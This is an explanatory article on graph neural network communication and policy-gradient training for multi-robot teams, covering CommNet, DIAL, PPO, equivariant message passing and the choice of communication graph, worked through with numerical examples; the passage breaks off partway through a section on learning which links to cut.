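# Graph neural networks for communication between agents, and policy-gradient methods for teams of differing agents

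## Why do agents with partial views need to exchange messages?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent can be a robot, a car at a junction or a unit in a video game. Most agents sense only part of their surroundings, and since about 2016 researchers have trained neural networks to choose both how agents act and what they send one another. One family of methods treats the team as a communication graph, with agents as nodes and an edge wherever one agent can send a message to another. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using its own vector and those of its neighbours, so that the messages inform each agent's choice of action. Training mostly uses policy gradients, which adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Much of this work concerns robots, whose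 radios have limited range and whose teams often mix machines with different bodies or jobs.

### Ten robots and a beacon

Suppose ten robots search a warehouse floor, laid out as a grid, for one stationary beacon. Each robot senses only the cells next to it. At each time step, it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A robot that reaches the beacon stops there and earns the team one point per step from then on. This game is a version of Predator-Prey, a standard test with predators instead of robots and a prey instead of the beacon. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) uses Predator-Prey as its example.

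A robot's observation is its sensor reading at that step plus its own position. The reward is the number of points the environment gives after the robots move. The return is the sum of all rewards from the current step on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A policy maps an agent's information to a probability for each action, and here it is a neural network with weights θ.

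These definitions let us calculate the value of a message. Suppose robot 1 has found the beacon, and robot 2 is six cells away and senses nothing. Let γ be 0.9 and the game run indefinitely. If robot 1 sends the beacon's coordinates, robot 2 can arrive after six steps and add 0.9⁶ / (1 − 0.9), about 5.3, to the team's return. If robot 2 instead keeps sweeping the floor and arrives after twenty steps, it adds about 1.2. The message therefore raises the team's return by roughly four points.

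Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, write this kind of problem as a partially observable Markov game, the tuple

⟨V, S, O, {σᵢ}, A, {Rᵢ}, T, γ⟩

- V is the set of n agents.
- S is the set of states. A state is a full description of the world, here the position of every robot and of the beacon.
- O = O₁ × … × Oₙ holds the observations, and the function σᵢ turns the state into agent i's observation oᵢ.
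- A = A₁ × … × Aₙ holds the joint actions, one action per agent.
- Rᵢ is agent i's reward function. In the search game all ten are the same.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- γ is the discount factor.

The model also includes a communication graph, whose edges depend on radio range and change over time. Agent i's neighbourhood Nᵢ is the set of agents with an edge to it at that moment. Without messages, agent i's policy is πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), the probability of action aᵢ given its own observation. With messages, the policy becomes πᵢ(aᵢ | o(Nᵢ)), which also depends on the neighbours' observations. When all agents share one reward, researchers usually call the problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

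### What makes the game hard

A robot with an empty sensor reading receives the same input whether the beacon lies three cells to its left or three to its right. The best action differs between the two cases, but no amount of training can teach the policy to tell them apart from this input alone. Memory helps a little. Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. But memory only recovers what the robot itself observed earlier. The robot can learn what a teammate senses now only through a message or the teammate's visible behaviour.

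If messages were free, instant and noiseless, every agent should send its observations to all the others at every step, and the team would then face a single-agent problem with pooled observations. That problem is still hard, but much easier than the one without pooling. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no algorithm can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The single-agent version is in the lower class PSPACE. Real channels do not bring the full benefit of pooling. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that sharing information can improve a team's performance, but that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. Amato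 describes their model as one in which messages carry a cost, which probably explains why their result differs from the free-message case, since each agent must still work out when to send a message.

The number of joint actions is also a problem. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and an eleventh robot multiplies that by five. A central controller would have to choose among them at every step. Separate policies need only 10 × 5 = 50 outputs in total, but the space of policies to search is still vast. For four agents with four actions, five possible observations and ten steps of history, Amato calculates that the number of joint policies has about 23.5 million digits.

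Agents with separate policies can also fail to coordinate. Two robots that meet head-on in an aisle can pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, but they collide if one goes left and the other goes right. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that treating a shared-reward game as a single-agent problem preserves the best achievable value but does not specify which of several equally good joint actions each agent will pick. The agents can settle on one by exchanging a message before they move.

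Another problem is non-stationarity. Each agent's teammates are part of its environment, so the environment's rules shift as they learn. Suppose robot 1 has learned to search the north aisle because its teammates go south. If some teammates then learn to go north, robot 1's experience is out of date even though the warehouse has not changed. According to *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this breaks the Markov assumption behind most single-agent algorithms, which is that the next state depends on the current state and action in a fixed way. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a learner cannot simply average the shifts away as random noise, because they come from the structured learning of the other agents. Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem if its teammates' policies are frozen,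 but not if they are still learning.

Messages only partly solve this problem. Knowing what a neighbour observes makes its next move easier to predict, but its policy can still change later.

### Policy gradients, critics and PPO

Policy-gradient methods handle the non-stationarity problem better than most. Amato reports a 2000 result by Peshkin and colleagues that the gradient of the team's return splits exactly into one gradient per agent. Agents that update at the same time, on the same episodes, therefore follow the gradient of the team's return together. Under mild assumptions they reach a local optimum, though it may be a poor one. Methods that learn only action values have no such guarantee.

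The basic estimate of the gradient is

g = E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) · Âₜ ]

Here E is an average over recorded time steps, π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step t, and ∇ gives the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The advantage, Âₜ, estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

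The advantage is measured against the prediction of a critic, a second network V that estimates the return from a given observation. The simplest advantage estimate is Âₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ), where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, if the critic predicts 4.0, the robot then collects 1 point, and the critic predicts 5.0 from the new position, the advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.5. Only training uses the critic, so a deployed robot carries just the policy.

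Plain policy gradients waste data, because several updates on one batch of experience can push the policy far from the behaviour that produced the batch. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) removes the incentive to go that far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜ(θ) Âₜ , clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ]

The ratio ρₜ(θ) = π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) / π(aₜ | oₜ; θ₀) compares the action's probability under the new weights θ with its probability under the weights θ₀ used to collect the data. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small constant, typically 0.2. If an action has advantage +2 and its probability has already risen by half, ρ is 1.5. The unclipped term is then 3.0, the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the minimum is 2.4. Raising the probability further doesn't increase this minimum,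 so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −2 and the ratio is the same, the terms are −3.0 and −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped −3.0, so the gradient still lowers the action's probability.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best variant that penalised large changes instead averaged 0.74, and the objective with no limit averaged −0.39 because it ended up far worse than random on one task. Each task involved a single robot, but PPO has since become a common base for team methods.

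### What agents share during training

The ten robots could each learn a separate network or all share one. Under parameter sharing, every robot runs a copy of the same weights, which are updated using the experience of all ten. This makes learning faster and leaves far fewer weights to fit. The copies can still act differently because each receives different observations, and designers often add the robot's index to its input to encourage specialisation. However, sharing weights makes behaviour less diverse, which matters when team members need to play distinct roles.

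A second choice is what information the agents may use during training. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use anything a simulator can provide, such as all observations, all actions and the true state, while each deployed agent acts only on its own observations and the messages it receives. Decentralised training rules out this global view during learning too, so robots could keep learning in the field, where the view is unavailable. Bettini and colleagues count learning that needs only local information and messages between neighbours as decentralised, whereas Amato would call it "distributed" or "networked". Amato also classes parameter sharing as a form of centralised training, because the robots must pool some information to keep their weights identical.

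More information in training does not reliably give better policies. According to Amato, independent PPO, whose critic receives only one agent's observations, and multi-agent PPO, whose critic receives the whole team's, typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks. A critic that receives only the true state can do harm. In the search game, such a critic always has the beacon's position, so its prediction is the same whether or not the robots have located the beacon. A detour to gather information then never appears useful, and the policy does not learn to make one. Amato's remedy is to give the critic the agents' histories along with the state.

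### From a shared channel to a graph

Before 2016, most designers of communicating teams wrote the message format by hand. Robot footballers, for example, broadcast their position and their distance from the ball. Learning a format by trial and error leads to a deadlock, because a useful message earns reward only if the receiver already responds to it correctly, and the receiver has no reason to respond until messages are useful. Two groups working at the same time solved this by making the channel differentiable. If a message is a vector of real numbers fed directly into the receiver's network, backpropagation can compute how a small change in the message would affect the receiver's error, and the sender can be adjusted using that gradient.

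Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) named their version differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the agents exchange real-valued messages with added noise. During execution, each value becomes a single bit, 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. The noise proved essential because it pushes messages towards two well-separated values, so rounding them to bits loses little information. DIAL learns action values by Q-learning, while later graph methods mostly use policy gradients, but in both cases gradients flow from the receiver back through the message to the sender.

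They tested DIAL on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, can leave a light switch on or off for the next visitor, and win if one of them correctly announces that everybody has been there. With three agents, DIAL and a trial-and-error baseline both learned the best policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL with shared parameters did best, and the baseline without sharing did no better than agents without messages. The test is small, with at most four agents and one-bit messages, but it isolates what the backward signal adds.

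CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced, uses one broadcast channel. Each of J agents encodes its observation as a vector h. Agent j then receives the average of everybody else's vectors,

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j,

and a network with shared weights merges cⱼ with hⱼ into a new vector. After a fixed number of such steps the vector determines the action. Because the average works for any J, agents can join or leave while the system runs.

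The main test of CommNet was a traffic junction with up to ten cars, each seeing only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. A run failed if any two cars collided within 40 steps. With the simplest network, cars without messages failed in 20.6% of runs and cars using CommNet in 2.2%. With a recurrent network that has memory (an LSTM), the rates were 9.4% and 1.6%. Memory alone therefore cut failures by more than half, and adding messages removed most of the rest. Even cars with no vision succeeded in about 90% of runs when they could communicate.

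Averaging is also CommNet's weakness. If one robot out of ten has found the beacon, each teammate receives its report with a weight of one ninth, mixed with eight reports of empty cells. In a team of a hundred, the weight is one in ninety-nine. Sukhbaatar and colleagues noticed that most of the message vectors their cars learned were close to zero. They suggested that the broadcast channel might be the cause, because messages obscure one another when all the agents send at once. A hundred robots that all reach one another also need 9,900 one-way links, compared with 600 if each receives from six neighbours, and many radios could not reach across the warehouse.

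The CommNet paper also tests a variant in which each agent averages only over the agents within range. On a harder map of four connected junctions, this variant failed in 21.1% of runs, against 22.5% for the full broadcast and 26.9% for no messages. Those differences are smaller than the spread between training runs, so the experiment shows only that local messages did no worse. That was enough to make them attractive, since they require less communication. However, a robot far from the one that found the beacon can't learn of it in a single exchange, and needs the robots in between to pass the news along over further rounds. Sukhbaatar and colleagues described the range-limited version as a dynamic graph, with an agent at each vertex and a set of neighbours that changes as the agents move, and they related their model to the graph neural networks of the time.

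## How does message passing turn neighbours' information into an agent's action?

In the range-limited version of CommNet, an agent averages its neighbours' vectors and merges the average with its own vector. Message passing generalises this by letting the agent transform the vectors before combining them, give some neighbours more weight than others, and repeat the exchange before it acts.

### One time step

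For one robot in the warehouse search, a time step runs as follows.

1. Encode: a small network, the encoder, turns the robot's observation into a vector of fixed length, for example 64 numbers.
2. Send: the robot transmits this vector to every robot in its neighbourhood, and receives theirs.
3. Transform: a second network turns each received vector into a message.
4. Combine: the robot adds or averages the messages, number by number, into a single vector.
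5. Update: a third network merges that vector with the robot's own.
6. Decode: a last network turns the result into a probability for each of the five moves, and the robot draws one.

Steps 2 to 5 form one round. Robots that move continuously need a different decoder, which outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the robot samples an action, such as a change of velocity. GPPO, Bettini and colleagues' graph-based version of PPO, uses one round and two decoders, one for the action and one for the critic's prediction, so the critic also uses the neighbours' information.

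Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues write steps 3 to 5 as one general formula:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = ψ( hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ , ⊕ φ( hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ , hⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ , eⱼᵢ ) ), combining over all j in N(i)

- hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is agent i's vector after layer l, and hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the encoder's output.
- N(i) is agent i's neighbourhood.
- eⱼᵢ holds any data about the edge from j to i, such as the distance between the two agents.
- φ is the network that builds a message, and ψ is the network that updates the agent's vector.
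- ⊕ is the combining operation: a sum, a mean or a maximum.

Graph convolution is a simple special case:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = σ( Σ wⱼᵢ / √(dᵢ dⱼ) · hⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W ), summing over all j in N(i)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours that agents i and j have, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the edge, which is 1 for a plain link. The nonlinear function σ is applied to each number separately, so that stacked layers can represent more than a weighted sum. If the graph links each agent to itself, the sum includes the agent's own vector. Dividing by √(dᵢdⱼ) keeps well-connected agents from dominating. For example, a message from a robot with two neighbours to a robot with eight has a weight of 1/√16, or one quarter. That weight depends only on the links, so a message from a robot that has found the beacon gets the same weight as one from an equally connected robot that has found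 nothing.

Graph attention replaces the fixed weight with one computed from the vectors themselves:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ αⱼᵢ hⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W, summing over all j in N(i)

The attention weight αⱼᵢ is the share of agent i's attention that goes to agent j, and the shares add up to 1. There are several ways to compute it. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control*, use the score

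sⱼᵢ = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, the dot multiplies two vectors of length d into one number, and √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The attention weight is then exp(sⱼᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all of agent i's neighbours. Suppose a robot has nine neighbours, and training has led the score of the one that found the beacon to be 4 and the other eight scores to be 0. The finder's weight is 54.6 / (54.6 + 8), about 0.87. CommNet's average would give it one ninth.

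### Two rounds by hand

For example, three robots might be in a line, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. Each holds a single number instead of a vector, and updates it by adding half the sum of its neighbours' numbers.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After round one | 1 + ½·0 = 1 | 0 + ½·(1 + 4) = 2.5 | 4 + ½·0 = 4 |
| After round two | 1 + ½·2.5 = 2.25 | 2.5 + ½·(1 + 4) = 5 | 4 + ½·2.5 = 5.25 |

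Robot 1's final value is a weighted sum of the starting values of robots 1, 2 and 3: 1.25 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.25 × 4. Robots 1 and 3 are not linked, but a quarter of robot 3's starting value reached robot 1 through robot 2, halving on each edge. Robot 1's own starting value has a weight of 1.25 because robot 2 sent a quarter of it back.

Each round moves information one edge further, so after L rounds an agent's vector depends only on agents within L edges. If the robot that found the beacon is four edges from a teammate, the teammate needs four rounds to receive the news within one time step. Robots with memory can also pass the news on more slowly, one edge per time step, if their messages draw on that memory.

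The sums also lose information. If the robots had started with 1, 1 and 0, robot 1 would again have ended with 2.25, so you cannot tell from this number alone whether robot 2 or robot 3 had something to report. Vectors with many entries make such collisions less of a problem. Keeping the result of every round also helps, because after round one robot 1 holds 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. According to Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, DGN, a graph method that learns action values, does this by using the vectors from both of its rounds to estimate those values.

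### Exchanging again or computing alone

A robot can run a two-layer network after a single radio exchange. It builds a small graph of itself and its neighbours and runs both layers on its own computer, updating its copies of the neighbours' vectors as it goes.

In the line of three, robot 1 would then receive only robot 2's starting value, 0. Robot 1 would calculate robot 2's next value as 0 + ½·1 = 0.5 and its own final value as 1 + ½·0.5 = 1.25. With real exchange, robot 2 holds 2.5 after round one and robot 1 ends with 2.25. Robot 1's local calculation leaves out robot 3, so the two robots disagree about robot 2's value. Robot 2 has links to both others, so its own local calculation gives the correct final value, 5.

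Repeated exchange avoids the disagreement but needs more messages. If each robot broadcasts once per round, two rounds take six broadcasts instead of three, and L rounds take L times as many as one round. Every robot must also wait for its neighbours' updated vectors before starting the next round.

Some published methods exchange messages repeatedly before an action and others only once, so a network's depth is a poor guide to how far its information travels. According to the survey by Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, HetNet, a method for teams of differing robots, has three layers and exchanges messages at each, while MAGEC, a method for patrolling robots, has ten layers and exchanges messages only once. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses repeated exchanges. In each round before an action, agents encode a message, select links, combine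 what they receive and update their vectors, and the links can differ from round to round.

On physical robots, communication delay can limit the number of message-passing layers. In *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021) sent five wheeled robots through a narrow passage. Each robot observed only its own position and goal, and learned about the others through messages. The team used a single layer because each additional layer would have needed another exchange within the same time step. With default settings and 200 messages per second, the radio network delivered only 44% of messages. After tuning, about 84% arrived within 20 milliseconds and the rest were lost. If losses were independent, a message crossing two edges at that rate would get through about 71% of the time.

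Even with only one round of message passing, the policy's success rate fell from 95.8% in simulation to 90.1% on the real robots when one central computer ran it for all five. It fell to 70.3% when each robot ran its own copy and communicated with the others directly by radio. Blumenkamp and colleagues attribute the added collisions mainly to communication delay.

### Why the numbering of agents does not matter

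Nothing in the message-passing formula depends on which robot is called number 1. Khan, Tolstaya and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Policy Gradients for Large Scale Robot Control*, state this precisely for a graph filter, which is the linear part of a graph convolution:

z = H(S)x = h₀x + h₁Sx + h₂S²x + … + h_K Sᴷx

The vector x holds one value per robot. S is a matrix with one row and one column per robot, and its entry for two different robots is zero unless they share an edge. Multiplying x by S therefore performs one exchange between neighbours, and Sᵏx carries information across k edges. The numbers h₀ to h_K are the learned weights. Khan and colleagues build S from the links and scale it by the robots' neighbour counts, but the result below holds for any such matrix.

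The hand-worked example is a graph filter. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked robots and 0 elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. One round multiplies the values by I + ½A, so two rounds multiply them by (I + ½A)² = I + A + ¼A². This is the filter with S = A, h₀ = 1, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = ¼.

Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and let Pᵀ be its transpose. Multiplying x by Pᵀ reorders the robots. The same reordering turns S into PᵀSP. The theorem is that, for every P,

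H(PᵀSP) Pᵀx = Pᵀ H(S) x

Relabelling the robots and then filtering gives the same result as filtering and then relabelling. This property is called permutation equivariance. Khan and colleagues credit the four-step proof to Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro.

1. Reordering and then undoing the reordering changes nothing, so PPᵀ = I.
2. Therefore (PᵀSP)² = PᵀS(PPᵀ)SP = PᵀS²P. Each further factor cancels in the same way, so (PᵀSP)ᵏ = PᵀSᵏP for every k.
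3. Adding up these powers with the weights hₖ gives H(PᵀSP) = Σ hₖ PᵀSᵏP = Pᵀ H(S) P.
4. Multiplying by Pᵀx gives Pᵀ H(S) PPᵀx = Pᵀ H(S) x, as the theorem requires.

The function σ acts on each robot's entry separately, so reordering the robots before or after applying it gives the same result. Stacked layers therefore keep the property. In the line of three robots, swapping the names of robots 1 and 2 changes the starting values to 0, 1 and 4 and the final values to 5, 2.25 and 5.25.

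The general formula has the same property as long as all agents share φ and ψ and the combining operation ignores order, but loses it if each agent has its own networks. This property can greatly reduce the training needed, because an ordinary network that takes all the agents' observations in a fixed order must learn from data that the possible orderings are equivalent, and ten robots have 3,628,800 of them.

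The theorem covers only relabelling. Khan and colleagues use it to justify keeping each robot's links fixed during training, but robots that move apart usually form a graph with a different shape, and the theorem does not relate the outputs on the two graphs. Their tests suggest that this matters, since training with links that changed as the robots moved was slower for small teams and did not converge for larger ones.

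### Why the same weights fit any number of neighbours

A conventional network has a fixed number of inputs. If ten robots each contribute 64 numbers, its first layer takes 640 inputs and has no place for an eleventh robot's numbers. In message passing, φ processes one neighbour at a time, and the combining step adds the messages into a vector of the same length whether there are three or thirty, so the matrix W also stays the same size. A graph filter has K + 1 weights however many robots there are.

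Wang and colleagues extend this to scenes with several kinds of object. Their network combines information about pursuers, evaders and obstacles separately, then joins the resulting vectors in a fixed order. The length of the final vector depends on the number of kinds, and a kind with no visible member contributes zeros.

Weights that fit a new number of neighbours may still work poorly. If a robot always had three neighbours in training, a sum over nine can produce values about three times larger than any the later layers received. A mean keeps the scale steady but loses the count, so the result is the same whether a robot has one neighbour reporting an obstacle or nine.

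### Relative positions on the edges

Suppose robot 1 senses the beacon one cell to its east and sends that fact to robot 2. Robot 2 can't locate the beacon from this message unless it also knows where robot 1 is. If robot 1 is five cells east of robot 2, the beacon is six cells east of robot 2. This is a reason to attach the robots' relative position to the edge, as part of eⱼᵢ.

Bettini and colleagues do this with both position and velocity. In GPPO, a robot's absolute position never enters the encoder. The network uses pᵢ − pⱼ and vᵢ − vⱼ, the differences between the two robots' positions and velocities, and computes

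hᵢ = ψ(zᵢ) + ⊕ φ(zⱼ ‖ eᵢⱼ), combining over all j in N(i)

where zᵢ is the encoded observation and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. Robots at (2, 3) and (5, 7) differ by (−3, −4). If the whole team moves ten metres east, they stand at (12, 3) and (15, 7) and still differ by (−3, −4), so the network's output is the same. This is translation invariance. What the team learns in one corner of the warehouse then carries over to the others.

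Fixed features of the environment also need to be given as relative positions. A robot that must reach a particular door can't find it from its teammates' relative positions, so its observation has to include the door's position relative to the robot. Khan and colleagues likewise describe each robot by its position relative to its goal.

### Rotating the scene

If the whole scene turns by 90 degrees, a good policy's movements should turn with it. Using relative positions as inputs does not ensure this, because a neighbour to the north and a neighbour to the east still produce different inputs, and the network has to learn each case from separate experience. A rotation-equivariant network has the property built in.

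*VariAntNet* (2025) achieves rotation equivariance without changing the network. It rotates each agent's observation into a standard orientation, runs the network, and rotates the resulting action back. Let R be the rotation that defines an agent's own frame, O its observation and m the network, which can be any function. The policy is f(O) = R·m(RᵀO). If a rotation Q turns the scene, O becomes QO and the frame becomes QR, so the new action is QR·m(RᵀQᵀQO) = Q·f(O). This guarantee holds only if the observation determines a direction. If the observed vectors sum to zero, *VariAntNet* applies no rotation.

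Wang and colleagues align the frame with the agent's own velocity and use the average position of the objects it can see to choose which side counts as left. As a result, mirroring the scene also mirrors the policy's action. An agent that is standing still has no velocity, so it uses the global axis instead. They tested the method on Spread, a simulated task in which agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. All policies were trained with the agents starting on the left side and then tested from other starting positions. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

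| Method | Left, as in training | Right | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: own frame and graph network | −21.4 | −20.2 | −22.0 |
| Own frame, ordinary network | −39.3 | −40.3 | −42.1 |
| Rotation-equivariant layers (SEGNN) | −45.3 | −49.2 | −44.7 |
| Multi-agent PPO, ordinary network | −50.7 | −72.7 | −70.9 |

Using the agent's own frame of reference keeps the score steady across starting positions, even with an ordinary network. The graph network raises the reward, but only in combination with that frame. Without it, the same graph network did poorly in training on three agents. The method also trains quickly. Two million steps with three agents took 378 seconds, compared with 278 seconds for ordinary multi-agent PPO and 18.2 hours for SEGNN, which builds the symmetry into every layer.

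In these tests, each agent runs its graph network over the objects it can see, and no messages pass between agents. *Complex-Valued GNNs for Distributed Basis-Invariant Control of Planar Systems* (Honor, Abdelnaby and Leahy, 2026) identifies a new problem that arises when agents with private frames exchange messages. In the first round, a robot without a compass or satellite positioning can measure its neighbours' velocities in its own frame. From the second round on, it receives hidden vectors that its neighbours computed in their own frames, and adding those together is meaningless.

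Their solution is to store every two-dimensional arrow as one complex number. Rotating an arrow then means multiplying it by a complex number c of length one. For any complex weight matrix W, W(cx) = c(Wx), so rotating before or after applying the weights gives the same result. A robot that knows the angle between its own frame and a neighbour's can rotate the incoming hidden vector into its own frame and add it. The activation function squashes the length of each number and turns it by a fixed learned angle, so it too gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after.

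Honor and colleagues trained the network, which used only local messages, to imitate a flocking controller that has information about every robot. Every version they trained closely matched the controller, even the smallest, with two layers of eight units. An ordinary graph network that received the angles as extra input never matched it, and got worse as it grew. When they cut the communication radius by 20%, the spread of the robots' velocities stayed within a factor of ten of the controller's, while the ordinary network's was nearly a hundred times larger. These results cover one task, learned by imitation instead of policy gradient.

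A built-in symmetry holds for a team of any size, so it should help when the team grows. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025) tested this in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, using a learned safety score that restricts drones to actions that keep them apart. They built in only shifts in position and rotations about the vertical axis, because gravity makes up and down different. They trained on eight simulated drones and tested on up to 512. At 512, the drones averaged 0.5 collisions each, against more than 1.5 for the same method without the symmetry. Both versions learned by imitating a controller that accounts for collisions. When they imitated one that ignores collisions, the averages were about 10 and 11, so the symmetry did little to make up for a poor controller.

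Symmetry can also do harm, because real scenes are rarely symmetric. McClellan, Brothers and colleagues (2025) examine this in *PEnGUiN*, which starts from a layer that is rotation-equivariant by design. Its messages depend on the squared distance between two agents, which rotation doesn't change:

mᵢⱼ = φₘ( hᵢ , hⱼ , |uᵢ − uⱼ|² )

Each agent also carries a position-like vector u, which the layer updates by

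uᵢ′ = uᵢ φₑ(mᵢ) + Σ (uᵢ − uⱼ) φᵤ(mᵢⱼ), summing over all j other than i

Here mᵢ is the sum of the messages to agent i, and φₑ and φᵤ each output a single number. If the scene rotates, every vector in the formula rotates with it and the numbers that scale the vectors stay the same, so uᵢ′ rotates too.

McClellan and colleagues trained agents with PPO on Spread and a chase task, using ten runs per method. In the symmetric versions, the equivariant networks did well and an ordinary graph network lagged. The equivariant networks lost much of their advantage when some of the sensed positions had a constant error, or when agents were penalised for entering one quarter of the map. To address this, McClellan and colleagues compute both an equivariant and an ordinary update and blend them using a learned number α, which ranges from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (equivariant) and can vary with an agent's position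 and type. The blend performed well under all these conditions, and with the penalty in place the network learned a lower α in the penalised quarter. Setting α by hand to 0 there and 1 elsewhere seemed to speed up learning further in the chase task, but the designer must know in advance where the symmetry breaks.

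## Which agents should be linked, and who decides?

Message passing works on any communication graph, but a designer or a learning algorithm has to choose which agents share an edge. The choice determines how many messages the team sends, how many edges information must cross to reach a distant agent, and whether the team needs a central computer.

### Linking agents that are close together

The simplest rule puts an edge between any two agents within a set distance, such as radio range. GPPO does this, as does InforMARL, a navigation method introduced in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation* (Nayak, Choi and colleagues, 2023). InforMARL's graph also has nodes for obstacles and goals. Edges between two agents run both ways because the agents can talk to each other, while an edge from an obstacle runs only towards the agent that senses it.

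A distance rule matches what a radio can do, but it doesn't control the number of neighbours. If forty robots gather around the beacon, each has 39 neighbours and a round uses 1,560 links. If the robots spread out, the graph can split into disconnected pieces.

Linking each agent to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours limits how much it has to communicate, however large the team. The usual example is DGN, from *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018). Its general definition lets the designer choose neighbours by distance or some other measure, and according to Nayak and colleagues it uses the three closest agents. Each agent sends its encoded observation to its neighbours, combines what it receives using attention weights, and repeats the exchange once.

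Linking each agent to only a few neighbours greatly reduces the number of messages. In a complete graph, where every agent has an edge to every other, n agents send n(n − 1) messages per round, which is 90 for ten agents and 999,000 for a thousand. With four neighbours each, they send 4n, or 40 and 4,000. These figures count one message per link. A radio broadcast can serve many links with one transmission, but each receiver still has to process every message that arrives.

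Nayak and colleagues object that the third-closest agent may be out of radio range, so real hardware often cannot follow DGN's rule. They also wrongly claim that linking each agent to its three closest always gives a connected graph. If four robots stand at one end of the warehouse and four at the other, each robot's three closest neighbours are in its own group, and no information passes between the groups.

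### A complete graph with learned weights

Both rules assume that nearby agents matter most. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its method, DICG, links every agent to every other and learns the strength of each link. The link between agents with encoded observations eᵢ and eⱼ gets the score eᵢᵀ W eⱼ, where W is a learned matrix. DICG turns these scores into strengths the same way attention turns scores into weights.

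The strengths fill a matrix M, which a graph convolution uses in place of a table of fixed links. Each row of M adds up to 1, so the convolution doesn't need to divide by the number of neighbours.

In one test by Li and colleagues, eight predators hunted eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. At least two predators had to be next to a prey to capture it, and the team received a penalty when a predator tried alone. As the penalty rose, the learned link strengths shifted towards predators further away, which could not have happened under a rule that linked only the closest agents.

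DICG comes in two versions. One feeds the combined vectors to the critic, so the graph disappears after training and the agents act without messages. The other feeds them to the policy, so the agents need the whole graph whenever they act. Li and colleagues trained both with PPO and compared them on three traffic junctions of increasing size:

| Share of successful runs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
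| No graph | 90.2% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Graph in the critic only | 95.6% | 90.8% | 82.2% |
| Graph in the policy | 98.1% | 80.5% | 22.8% |

On the hard map, cars that received everybody's information did far worse than cars that received none. This fits CommNet's difficulty with many simultaneous messages, although here the weights were learned. The critic did better with the same information. When the researchers replaced its learned weights with equal ones, success on the hard map fell to 72.0%, so most of the gain over having no graph came from the learned weights. On a very difficult StarCraft II battle, however, the policy version was the only one of their networks to win any games, winning about 9%.

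### Learning which links to cut

Softmax never produces an attention weight of exactly zero, and this matters more as the team grows. In the earlier example, the robot that found the beacon had a weight of 0.87 among nine neighbours. Among 999 neighbours, if its score were the same and the other 998 still scored 0, its weight would be 54.6 / (54.6 + 998), or about 0.05.

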